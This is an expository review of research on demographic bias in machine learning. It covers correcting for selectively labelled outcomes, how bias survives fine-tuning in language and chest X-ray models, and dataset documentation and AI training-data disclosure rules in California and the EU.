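### Learning from rejected applicants

*Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) proposes FairAll, a method for institutions that make decisions repeatedly, such as a university that admits students every year. FairAll uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses each record into a short list of numbers and is trained to rebuild the record from them.

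1. Train the autoencoder on a large set of records that have features and group labels but no outcomes. The model receives each person's group separately, so the compressed description has little reason to repeat it.
2. Give each new applicant a probability of acceptance, and decide by a random draw.
3. Observe the outcomes of the accepted applicants, then retrain the autoencoder on accepted and rejected applicants together.
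4. Train a predictor of outcomes on the accepted applicants, weighting each by 1 divided by their probability of acceptance. Someone accepted with a probability of 0.1 counts ten times, to stand in for similar applicants whom the draw rejected.
5. Update the acceptance probabilities and return to step 2.

Rejected applicants can contribute to step 3 because the payoff from rejecting someone is always known to be zero. Accepting a suitable person earns 1 − c, where c is the cost of an acceptance, and accepting an unsuitable one loses c.

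The researchers ran 200 rounds on datasets about reoffending (Compas), credit and medical care. "Gain" is the average payoff per 100 applicants, and "gap" is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates in percentage points:

| Method | Compas gain | Compas gap | Credit gain | Credit gap | Medical gain | Medical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairAll | 6.2 | 10.4 | 20.3 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
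| FairAll, ignoring rejected applicants after step 1 | 2.3 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| Earlier method with a fairness rule | 3.6 | 10.8 | 19.4 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Earlier method without one | 4.6 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 10.8 | 7.6 | 19.1 |

Using the rejected applicants clearly raised the gains but had less effect on fairness. The gaps of the first three methods differ by at most about two points, which is roughly the variation between repeated runs.

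FairAll assumes that the quality the institution cares about, such as academic potential, is equally common in every group, and that recorded outcomes such as grades measure it with bias. Assuming equal rates may be reasonable for potential, but it is wrong for a disease that is more common in one sex. None of the three real datasets records this quality, so the results cannot confirm that it is equally common across groups. Rateike and colleagues also assume that the institution can accept any number of people and that its decisions do not change who applies later.

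### Estimating the missing test results

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) presents a method for data in which untested people count as healthy. The method uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between filling in missing values and refitting a model to the completed data.

1. Train a disease model on tested people only. Train a second model to estimate t̂, each person's probability of being tested, from their features and group.
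2. Give everyone a working label Q. For tested people, Q is the test result, and for the rest it is the disease model's current prediction, such as 0.3.
3. Retrain the disease model on everyone. Its new predictions, ŷ, should minimize the sum of loss(Q, ŷ) + Q × loss(ỹ, ŷt̂), where ỹ is the recorded label, which is 0 for every untested person.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle.

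The first part of the sum keeps predictions close to the working labels. In the second part, ŷt̂ is the predicted chance that a person is both ill and tested, and so recorded as ill. For an untested person, the second part lowers the prediction, and lowers it more when testing was likely. With Q = 0.3, for example, the prediction that minimizes the sum is about 0.24 if t̂ is 0.8 and about 0.29 if t̂ is 0.2. This adjustment is meant to offset the advantage that frequent testing gives a group in the recorded labels.

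In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of the people, and tested the lower-risk group twice as often as the higher-risk group. The new method had a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested people as healthy. A model trained only on tested people had a higher median, 0.815, but its worst result across the simulated diseases was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method. The new method also had the smallest median difference between groups in how well it separated ill from healthy people.

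Chang and Wiens then used real records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so they treated the recorded diagnoses as correct and hid some of them according to invented testing rules. Their method reached a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses but not far above the 0.5 of guessing. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller differences between groups, but all were less accurate overall.

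The method relies on three main assumptions: the recorded features include everything that affects both testing and illness, group membership affects testing but has no separate effect on illness, and everyone has some chance of being tested. If a certain kind of patient is never tested, the method can only extrapolate from other patients.

### Correcting the fairness measurement

Selective labels also distort audits, because a developer can compare a model's errors only among people whose outcomes are known. In *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) correct the measurement without changing the model. Their method requires a second sample that represents the whole population and includes group labels, but this sample doesn't need to include outcomes.

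The method assumes that ill people and healthy people each fall into several overlapping clusters, such as mild and severe cases among the ill. Groups may differ in how common each cluster is, and selection may overrepresent some clusters in the labeled records, but the clusters themselves must be the same everywhere. The method first fits the clusters to both samples. It then weights each labeled record by how common such records are among ill people in the group, divided by how common they are among labeled ill people.

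Suppose half of the ill people in a group have mild cases, but only 20% of the labeled ill people do. A model detects 40% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones. Its true positive rate on the labeled records is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%. Weighting mild cases by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and severe ones by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 lowers the estimate to the correct 65%.

On simulated data with the strongest selection, uncorrected estimates of the gap between groups were off by 0.25 to 0.4 on average. The corrected estimates had much smaller errors, which barely grew as selection became stronger. This was a favorable test, because the researchers generated the data from the kind of clusters that their method assumes and supplied the correct number of clusters.

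The researchers also audited MutPred2, a program that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. The labeled variants often lacked the patient's ancestry, so they took ancestry from a separate collection of 851,704 unlabeled variants. They found only small gaps between ancestry groups. At one threshold, the estimated true positive rate was 56.6% for variants seen only in Europeans and 55.5% for those seen only in people of African ancestry. No complete set of diagnoses exists to check these estimates.

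### Why unrecorded reasons limit every correction

Each correction replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption. Without an assumption, as Balachandar and colleagues point out, it is possible that all of the untested people have the disease or that none do. In the earlier example, group B has 40 known cases and 600 untested people, so its prevalence could be anywhere from 4% to 64%. For group A, the range is 8% to 28%.

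Doctors may test patients because they look ill or are in pain, but not record these signs. Untested patients are then healthier than tested patients with the same record, and no analysis of the recorded features can show how much healthier. Similarly, *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that observational data alone cannot show whether differences between groups come from biased labels or from real differences in health.

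Outside information can narrow the possibilities. Balachandar and colleagues set their model to assume that about 2% of the women would develop breast cancer, and it learned a more plausible link between age and risk. They could partly check its predictions because some women without a mammogram returned for a later visit. Among these women, cancer had developed in 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest.

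However, knowing the overall prevalence reveals little about differences between groups. If a hospital knew that 10% of the 2,000 people in the earlier example were ill, it could work out that doctors had missed 80 cases. But it could not tell whether 60 of those cases were in group B, which would make prevalence equal in the two groups, or all 80 were, which would make prevalence 8% in group A and 12% in group B.

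### What random testing or approval would add

Random testing removes the influence of unrecorded reasons for testing, because selection doesn't depend on how ill someone looks. If the hospital tested 100 of group B's 600 untested people at random and found 10 ill, it could estimate the group's prevalence at 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 6% to 14%. A bank could similarly approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject. FairAll uses random draws for this purpose, although its estimates become unstable when some people have a very low chance of acceptance.

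In such an experiment, the bank would lose money on some loans, and a borrower who defaults may be worse off than one who was refused. A court cannot reasonably release defendants by lottery, but it may already assign them to judges almost at random. Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of their defendants, and 14%, 16% and 18% of those released reoffend. If the trend continued, 20% would reoffend under a judge who released everyone, which gives an estimate of the rate for all defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the nearly random assignment of New York City bail judges to correct for missing outcomes. They report that their algorithms eliminated discrimination, as they measure it, and predicted misconduct more accurately.

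Randomization reveals only the outcome that someone records. Even if a court released everyone, arrest records would still reflect where the police patrol.

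## What survives fine-tuning and reaches deployed systems

Developers usually train a pretrained model further or give it instructions before using it to sort job applications, answer questions or read X-rays. Researchers have found that a bias from pretraining can fade during this work, survive it or become harder to see.

### What later training can change

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, usually labeled dataset for a particular task. Fine-tuning all of the model's parameters can in principle overwrite associations from pretraining. But developers often freeze the pretrained part and train only a small classifier on top of it, which takes less computation and fewer labels. The frozen part then converts each record into the same numbers as before.

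Chat models go through two more kinds of training. In instruction training, the model learns to imitate good answers to requests. In training on human preferences, people compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Preference training can teach a model not to insult a group by name, because the people rating the answers can see the insult. They are less likely to notice a bias that shows only when someone compares conversations. If a model calls the writer of a message careless, a rater can't tell whether it would have done the same had the message been written in another dialect.

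Many systems rely on a prompt, a written instruction such as "Rate this applicant from 1 to 5", instead of extra training for their particular task. A prompt can change what a model does without changing any of its internal numbers.

### Biased word representations and biased applications

Before today's language models, many programs used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the contexts where it appears in unlabeled text. Researchers often measured bias in these lists and assumed it would affect any program that used them. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption on hundreds of trained models.

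The experiments used two common kinds of embeddings, word2vec and fastText, and two tasks. One was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The other was English coreference, which means working out whom a word like "she" refers to. In a sentence about a nurse who treated a farmer "because she was screaming", a biased program may wrongly link "she" to the nurse.

For each embedding, the researchers measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the word version of the picture test that Steed and Caliskan ran on image models. They then trained a program for the task and compared its errors between groups. To make the embedding more or less biased, they either deleted up to 5% of the training sentences or moved words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or farther apart after training. Then they repeated both measurements.

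WEAT did not consistently predict biased behavior. In coreference, the two measurements were moderately correlated when the system used word2vec, but not when it used fastText. In English hate speech detection, there was no overall correlation. Moving the word vectors after training gave a moderate positive correlation with the gap in true positive rates, while deleting sentences gave a moderate negative one. In Spanish, there were almost no positive correlations for bias against either women or migrants.

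The embeddings stayed fixed while the programs trained on their tasks, so fine-tuning cannot have erased their bias. A mismatch between the measurements better explains some of the results. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the task data, so that both measurements concerned the same bias. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in the coreference program's F1 score.

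The choice of test data matters for newer models too. Earlier researchers had found that a measure of internal gender bias correlated strongly with bias in applications, but they had calculated both on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) calculated the internal measure on a different dataset, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025).

### How much the fine-tuning data explain

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, asked the same question about RoBERTa, a language model that developers fine-tune for many tasks. They trained it to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages.

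To measure bias before fine-tuning, they gave the model sentences such as "she is a nurse" and calculated

log(p_she/π_she) − log(p_he/π_he),

where p is the probability of the sentence with the occupation and π is its probability with the occupation hidden. If "nurse" makes the "she" sentence four times as likely and the "he" sentence half as likely, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. For the comments, they measured how negative the model's descriptions of people were when it read terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

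After fine-tuning models, researchers compared true positive rates for biographies of women and men, and false positive rates for harmless comments that mentioned each of 50 identity terms. Bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias afterward, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. The correlation could come from bias inherited from pretraining or from the fine-tuning data, which contain many of the same stereotypes as the pretraining data.

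The researchers therefore changed the model before fine-tuning it by adding random noise to its word representations, removing a direction associated with bias, or skipping pretraining. The gaps between groups barely changed. The gaps of the randomized models correlated with those of the ordinary model at 0.93 for occupations and 0.64 for identity terms. At every level of bias removal, the model was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon from a man's biography as from a woman's. In the comment task, skipping pretraining or adding noise modestly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against the term "gay".

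A regression pointed to the fine-tuning data:

| Change | Associated change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 10% more women's biographies in an occupation | Women's true positive rate relative to men's rises 6.5% |
| Pronoun score before fine-tuning falls by 0.3 | The same ratio rises 0.5% |
| 10% more toxic comments among those that mention a term | False positive rate rises 6.3% |
| Negative sentiment before fine-tuning rises by 0.1, one standard deviation | False positive rate rises 3.7% |

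Balancing the numbers of women's and men's biographies in the fine-tuning data doesn't change how those biographies describe women and men. When the researchers equalized the numbers in each occupation, the gaps hardly changed, and the new gaps correlated with the old ones at 0.94.

Another test shows that pretraining still matters. The researchers deleted from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned an identity term. The old pattern of bias survived almost unchanged in the pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.93, but vanished in the model without pretraining, where the correlation was 0.09. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult, since the fine-tuned model labeled the word toxic even when it appeared alone.

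Pretraining and fine-tuning data can therefore each be enough to produce the same bias, so an experiment that removes only one of them will show little improvement. The small effect of cleaning the pretrained model is thus weaker evidence against bias being inherited from pretraining than it first appears.

Debiasing can also carry over from one task to another. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tuned models on one or more tasks with a penalty for bias, then fine-tuned them on a new task without the penalty. The paper reports that this reduced bias in the new task. It worked better than removing a single direction from the word representations, possibly because it retrains the model.

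### Dialect prejudice and preference training

The strongest evidence that bias persists comes from models not fine-tuned for the decision in question. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers.

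The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. They inserted each version into an unfinished sentence, such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be', and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". Tweets with unmatched meanings gave broadly similar results. None of these prompts mentioned race. To measure overt stereotypes, the researchers used prompts that named African Americans.

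The five adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly with African Americans by name were all positive, including "passionate" and "intelligent". The five it linked most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". To see whether preference training caused this split, the researchers compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. The table shows the average favorability of the top adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2:

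| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, by name | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers, judged by dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide racism without removing it. Their results support a narrower claim, that overt stereotypes improved and covert ones did not clearly change. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones had weaker overt prejudice but stronger covert prejudice, even though they were better at predicting text in the dialect.

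The researchers then asked the models to make decisions about the writers. All the models tended to match African American English with less prestigious jobs, although dialect explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige (R² = 0.193). In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the conviction rate was 68.7% for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. In imaginary murder cases where the sentence was either death or life imprisonment, the death sentence rate was 27.7% for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

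These differences show that dialect can change a model's output, but they are a poor estimate of what would happen in a court or hiring office, because a real file contains much more than one tweet and some of the models, such as GPT-2, were already obsolete. Hofmann and colleagues didn't search any training corpus. They suggest that models learned the prejudice from web pages, including ones that mock the dialect, and that developers filter out overt racism but have no comparable measures against covert racism.

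### Tests on newer models

The covert bias has appeared again in later models, including the 19 that Törnberg tested as annotators. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 tweet pairs to test three models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The researchers divided the average difference between the two versions' ratings by the standard deviation of the differences, and counted results above 0.5 as at least moderate.

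When models rated the tweets one at a time, their ratings favored standard English on nearly every trait, but most effects in Llama were below 0.5. The difference for "articulate" was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. When the researchers showed both versions side by side, the number of traits with effects above 0.5 in DeepSeek-V3 rose from 8 to 11 of 12. This matters for tools that rank candidates against each other. The increase was not consistent across other versions of Llama.

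Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect often increased the bias in side-by-side ratings, which they say contradicts Hofmann and colleagues. But the tests differed, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any text in the dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues added a dialect label to a tweet that the model could already read. *Aligning to What?* (2025) challenges Hofmann and colleagues more directly. It used the earlier probing method to study preference training, and all of its models had unfavorable associations with African Americans even when the prompt named the group. The finding of covert prejudice has therefore held up better than the claim that overt stereotypes have become positive.

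Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, ran a smaller experiment on three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, released in 2025. They gave the models 15 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in standard English and the other in African American English, and asked them to choose three of six adjectives for each writer. Claude chose "lazy" for 10 of the writers of African American English and 3 of the writers of standard English. It chose "intelligent" for 7 of the writers of African American English and 14 of the writers of standard English. When asked whether each writer was a software engineer or a janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 writers of African American English and about half of the writers of standard English.

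Fifteen pairs is a very small sample, and some pairs differ in more than dialect. For example, one standard sentence uses "I am exhausted", while its counterpart uses "tired as hell", which is coarser in any dialect. The forced choices also require a model to make judgments about people with almost no information about them. Asking Claude to reason step by step about possible bias reduced the difference, so at least some of it depends on the prompt.

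Fine-tuning to reduce dialect bias has had mixed success. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give both the dialect and standard versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. When Llama rated tweets one at a time, the training narrowed the gap for about half the traits and widened it for others. Its ratings improved even less reliably when it compared the two versions side by side.

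### Chest X-ray models

A biased medical model can miss a disease, and researchers can check for this by comparing its answers with diagnoses. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) examines a model that other developers offered as a starting point for X-ray software. It was trained first on ordinary photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 from India and the rest from the United States. The X-rays had target labels, but software had extracted them from radiologists' reports.

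The developers did not release the model. Users could only send it an image and get back a list of numbers, so the pretrained part stayed frozen. Glocker and colleagues trained three classifiers on these numbers, using 76,205 X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. For comparison, they used a conventional network that was also first trained on ordinary photographs, but training on the same X-rays could change all of its internal numbers.

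They tested all four on other CheXpert images, resampled to balance race, age and disease. The table shows how often each model recognized an X-ray with no disease as healthy:

| Model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 78% | 82% |
| Frozen model, simplest classifier | 76% | 82% |
| Frozen model, three-layer classifier | 74% | 83% |
| Frozen model, five-layer classifier | 73% | 81% |

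The gap was wider with the frozen model. For fluid around the lungs, the frozen model's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than its average across groups. However, in the test for healthy X-rays, the AUC was 0.02 lower for women than for men in all four models, so the frozen model was no more unequal than the others at ranking healthy X-rays above diseased ones. Some of the extra gap in the table may come from using the same cutoff for both sexes.

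The large share of Indian images may have contributed to the racial differences, but Glocker and colleagues knew too little about the training data to establish this. The comparison also changed several things at once, because the two models had different pretraining and only one could adapt fully to Stanford's patients.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined CheXzero, which is closer to the unlabeled case. Its developers started with CLIP and continued training it on X-rays and written reports from MIMIC, a Boston hospital collection, without any disease labels. CheXzero needs no fine-tuning to make a diagnosis. It compares an image with two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and measures which fits better.

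On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero detected three conditions about as well as radiologists or better, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938. But its rates of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than the rates of three radiologists who read the same images. In the MIMIC dataset, the model wrongly classified women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than others. Among women, this error rate was about 20 percentage points higher at ages 18 to 40 than above 80.

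Underrepresentation in the data does not easily explain these gaps. Women appear in 48% of the MIMIC images that Yang and colleagues analyzed, and there are nearly as many images of people aged 18 to 40 as of people over 80. In groups where the model missed illness more often, it also raised false alarms less often. This could happen if the model learned that young people are usually healthier and applied the same cutoff to everyone. Using different cutoffs for different groups might even out the missed diagnoses, but more healthy young people would get false alarms.

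In PadChest, a Spanish collection, the researchers examined 48 kinds of findings. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of them, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20 points for 45. Some of these figures are based on few cases. The largest sex gap, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, came from only 102 images.

CheXzero's internal representations also predicted patients' sex and age very accurately and their race fairly well, while radiologists could barely tell race from an X-ray. The model could therefore have used demographic information when diagnosing disease, but this result doesn't show that it did.

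CheXzero, which was pretrained without disease labels, had smaller gaps on MIMIC than a supervised model of similar accuracy, but generally larger gaps on the four outside datasets. A hospital therefore can't infer from small gaps on the developer's own data that the gaps will be small among its patients.

The prompt can affect how much demographic bias newer general-purpose models show. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 diagnostic cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. Basic prompts produced ten significant differences in accuracy between groups. Prompts that asked the models to reason step by step produced none, although the study could have missed small differences.

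### Why the results differ

The studies differed in how much later training could replace what a model had learned. Steed and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of labeled biographies and let fine-tuning change the whole model. Hofmann and colleagues used no task-specific training data, and neither did the tests of CheXzero. Glocker and colleagues had many X-rays, but they kept the model frozen while training their classifiers. Pretraining should matter most when developers adapt a model lightly, and *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* supports this. It examines newer prompt-adapted models, including Mistral, and reports results that contrast with the weak inheritance of bias found after fine-tuning.

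The tasks also differ in how much evidence the model is given. A biography usually contains good evidence of the person's occupation, so fine-tuning can teach a model to rely on it. A tweet contains almost no evidence about whether its writer committed a crime, so a model that has to answer can rely only on associations it already has.

Some of the disagreement comes from how bias is measured. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that different tests of internal associations can give conflicting results, and that a model's score can improve without its behavior changing. Hofmann and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing decisions as well as adjectives, although the decisions were hypothetical.

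Each study also observed only part of the path from a corpus to a harmed person. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues changed the training text in some runs and measured the effect on task errors. Steed and colleagues started with the pretrained model. The dialect and X-ray studies started with finished models, so they can show biased outputs but not which training data caused them.

### Evidence from systems in use

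The studies above tested models, and none followed job applicants, defendants or patients whose treatment depended on the model. The X-rays came from archives, and a radiologist using CheXzero might have caught some of its mistakes or trusted it and repeated them. Hofmann and colleagues note that employers already use software to analyze applicants' social media posts, which makes harm from dialect prejudice plausible, but they did not measure it in any such product.

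Researchers have measured bias in at least one widely used medical system. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* cites a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that American health systems used to identify patients who needed extra care. The algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients, in a population of millions. The bias arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a substitute for how ill the patient was, and less money was being spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. It did not come from pretraining on unlabeled data.

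## What dataset documentation records and how much is published

Dataset documentation records where the data came from, whom they concern, and what choices were made, such as having the American health-care algorithm predict costs instead of illness. Anyone who had read about that choice could have questioned it before hospitals adopted the system. Documentation can help people work out where to look for bias, though it doesn't remove it.

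### Datasheets and data statements

Electronic components come with datasheets that list their operating characteristics and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that datasets should have them too. Their version has more than fifty questions about why and how people made a dataset, what it contains and who maintains it. Several of the questions bear on demographic bias:

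| Question, in short | Bias that an honest answer could expose |
|---|---|
| Is this a sample of a larger set, and does it represent that set? | A crawl that reaches few sites from some countries |
| Did the makers remove any records? | A word list that deletes harmless pages about gay people |
| Did people report each value, or did a model guess it? | Pseudo-labels that are less accurate for one group |
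| What information is missing from individual records, and why? | Loan outcomes that exist only for approved applicants |
| Which subpopulations does the dataset identify, and how large are they? | A group with too few members to train or test on |

Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset makers read all the questions in a datasheet before collecting any data, while the plan is still easy to change. They oppose automating the answers because the makers would no longer have to think the questions through. They also caution that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. A company could describe a sample as representative when it isn't, and a reader would need the data to check.

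Checking what a filter removed also requires the raw data. Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4's word list removed only because they could rebuild the corpus from a public crawl without that filter. If a company crawls the web privately and throws away the pages it rejects, nobody can run the same test on its dataset.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed a similar document, the data statement, for language data. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tackling Documentation Debt* that it must include the language variety and the speakers' demographics. For C4, the makers would have to report which kinds of English the corpus contains, and might have noticed that very little of it is close to African American English. Demographics are much easier to record for 50 recruited speakers than for a web crawl.

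A third format, the Dataset Nutrition Label, consists of numbers, such as how often each value occurs and how often two values occur together. In a hospital dataset, a count of diagnoses by sex could show that women have fewer recorded heart attacks than men, but not whether doctors missed some in women.

### Documentation debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the repairs they will have to make later because they wrote code in a hurry. Bender and other researchers applied the idea to training sets that nobody documented and that are now too large to document, and called this "documentation debt". Fabris and colleagues extend the term to a whole field of research. They attribute the debt to opacity, where a dataset has no good description, and sparsity, where a good description exists but doesn't reach the people who need it.

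Their best example is German Credit, which contains records of people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. Of the 558 articles on algorithmic fairness that they examined, 35 used it. One column combines marital status and sex. One of its values covers both single men and women who were married, separated or divorced, although the original documentation says that each value applies only to men or only to women. Nobody can recover the applicants' sex from this column, so a study that uses it to compare men with women is comparing the wrong groups.

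Another researcher published a corrected version of the dataset with a report on the mistakes. This did not stop the error. Fabris and colleagues found that many fairness studies still extracted sex from the old version years later. Some of those researchers may never have seen the correction, so this is weak evidence about whether documentation changes what people do.

### BookCorpus and its copies

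In 2014, researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT introduced BookCorpus, a set of 11,038 free books from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books. They wanted to train a program that matches film dialogue with passages in the corresponding book. Other developers later used BookCorpus to help train more than thirty language models, including Google's BERT and some of OpenAI's GPT models. The published description of BookCorpus was a short paragraph and six statistics, such as the number of words.

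Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus seven years after the dataset was created, in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. The Toronto team that built BookCorpus no longer distributed it, but Bandy and Vincent found the files through a security flaw in the team's website, which they reported. Only 7,185 of the books were unique. The other files were duplicates, and six books appeared five times each.

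Romance made up 26.1% of BookCorpus, compared with 16.0% of the books on Smashwords in April 2021. Changes on the site after 2014 may explain part of this gap, and duplicate books in BookCorpus also affect the count. BookCorpus was limited to free books of more than 20,000 words, which could favor some genres and authors. Among free books on Smashwords, the most prolific 10% of authors wrote 59% of the words.

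Bandy and Vincent worry that some of the romance novels could teach a model gender stereotypes. One novel is tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent did not measure how common such books are or whether any model had learned from them.

BookCorpus has no record of its writers' sex, race or nationality, so the researchers who later documented it answered "No" to the datasheet's question about subpopulations. Late documentation can recover duplicates and genres from the files, but not facts that nobody collected. Several other answers in the datasheet are "Unknown", including when the original researchers gathered the books.

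More information disappeared as people copied and rebuilt the collection. The original files sorted the books into 16 genre folders, but a second version merged them all into two files with one sentence per line. Someone with only that version could not easily count the romance novels. In 2020, the programmer Shawn Presser released a replacement, BookCorpusOpen, collected from the same site. The Pile, a large public collection of training text, then included it under the name BookCorpus2.

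BookCorpusOpen, the replacement for BookCorpus, has its own skews. It had 154 books about Christianity and 229 about Islam, while Smashwords listed 2,671 about Christianity and 1,305 about Islam. These figures count books by subject, not by their authors' beliefs. If a developer reports only that a model trained on The Pile, readers won't learn any of this. If they look up "BookCorpus", they may find figures for a different set of books.

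Models often lack documentation too. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The analysis found that only 44.2% of the models there had a model card, the page where developers normally describe a model and its training data.

### How much AI companies disclose

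*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for the information they publish about their main AI models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which let anyone download their models, averaged 30, so a company can release a model openly without explaining what data it was trained on.

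The fall in the average partly reflects changes in the index. The researchers rewrote many of the criteria, added companies and had to gather information themselves for six of the companies covered. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Twenty of the 100 criteria concern training data. They cover its sources, processing, size, languages and subject areas, and whether any outsider has access to it. One covers the pay, location and labor protections of workers hired to create data. None concerns the demographics of the people who wrote the rest of the data or appear in it, so a company could meet all twenty without publishing anything about how well the data represent women or Black people.

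### California's disclosure law

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 law has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why.

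The law requires developers to describe the types of labels in labeled datasets, but only the "general characteristics" of unlabeled ones, so its requirements are vaguest for the data that outsiders find hardest to assess. None of the twelve topics it lists concerns demographic groups, although the list is open-ended.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in a few paragraphs. OpenAI writes that it uses public data, data from partners and users, and synthetic data, amounting to "trillions of tokens". The summary names no dataset and gives no demographic information. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, describes its sources in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", a phrase that could apply to almost any language model. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details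 in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes early filings by OpenAI and Anthropic as similarly broad.

### The European Union's training summary

The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train any general-purpose AI model on the European market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes bias among its reasons for the rule. A company that builds a product on someone else's model could use the summary to judge how diverse the training data are, and then take steps against discrimination.

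Developers fill in a standard form, in which they name the large public datasets they used, describe the pages they crawled, and choose one of three size ranges for each type of data. They don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, but the EU's AI Office could enforce it only from August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when it took effect, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

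Few developers were quick to publish summaries of their training content. By January 12, 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five, none from a major developer. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) July 29, four days before enforcement started. The blogger Kieran Maynard noted that summer that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not yet used the form, though they may have done so since.

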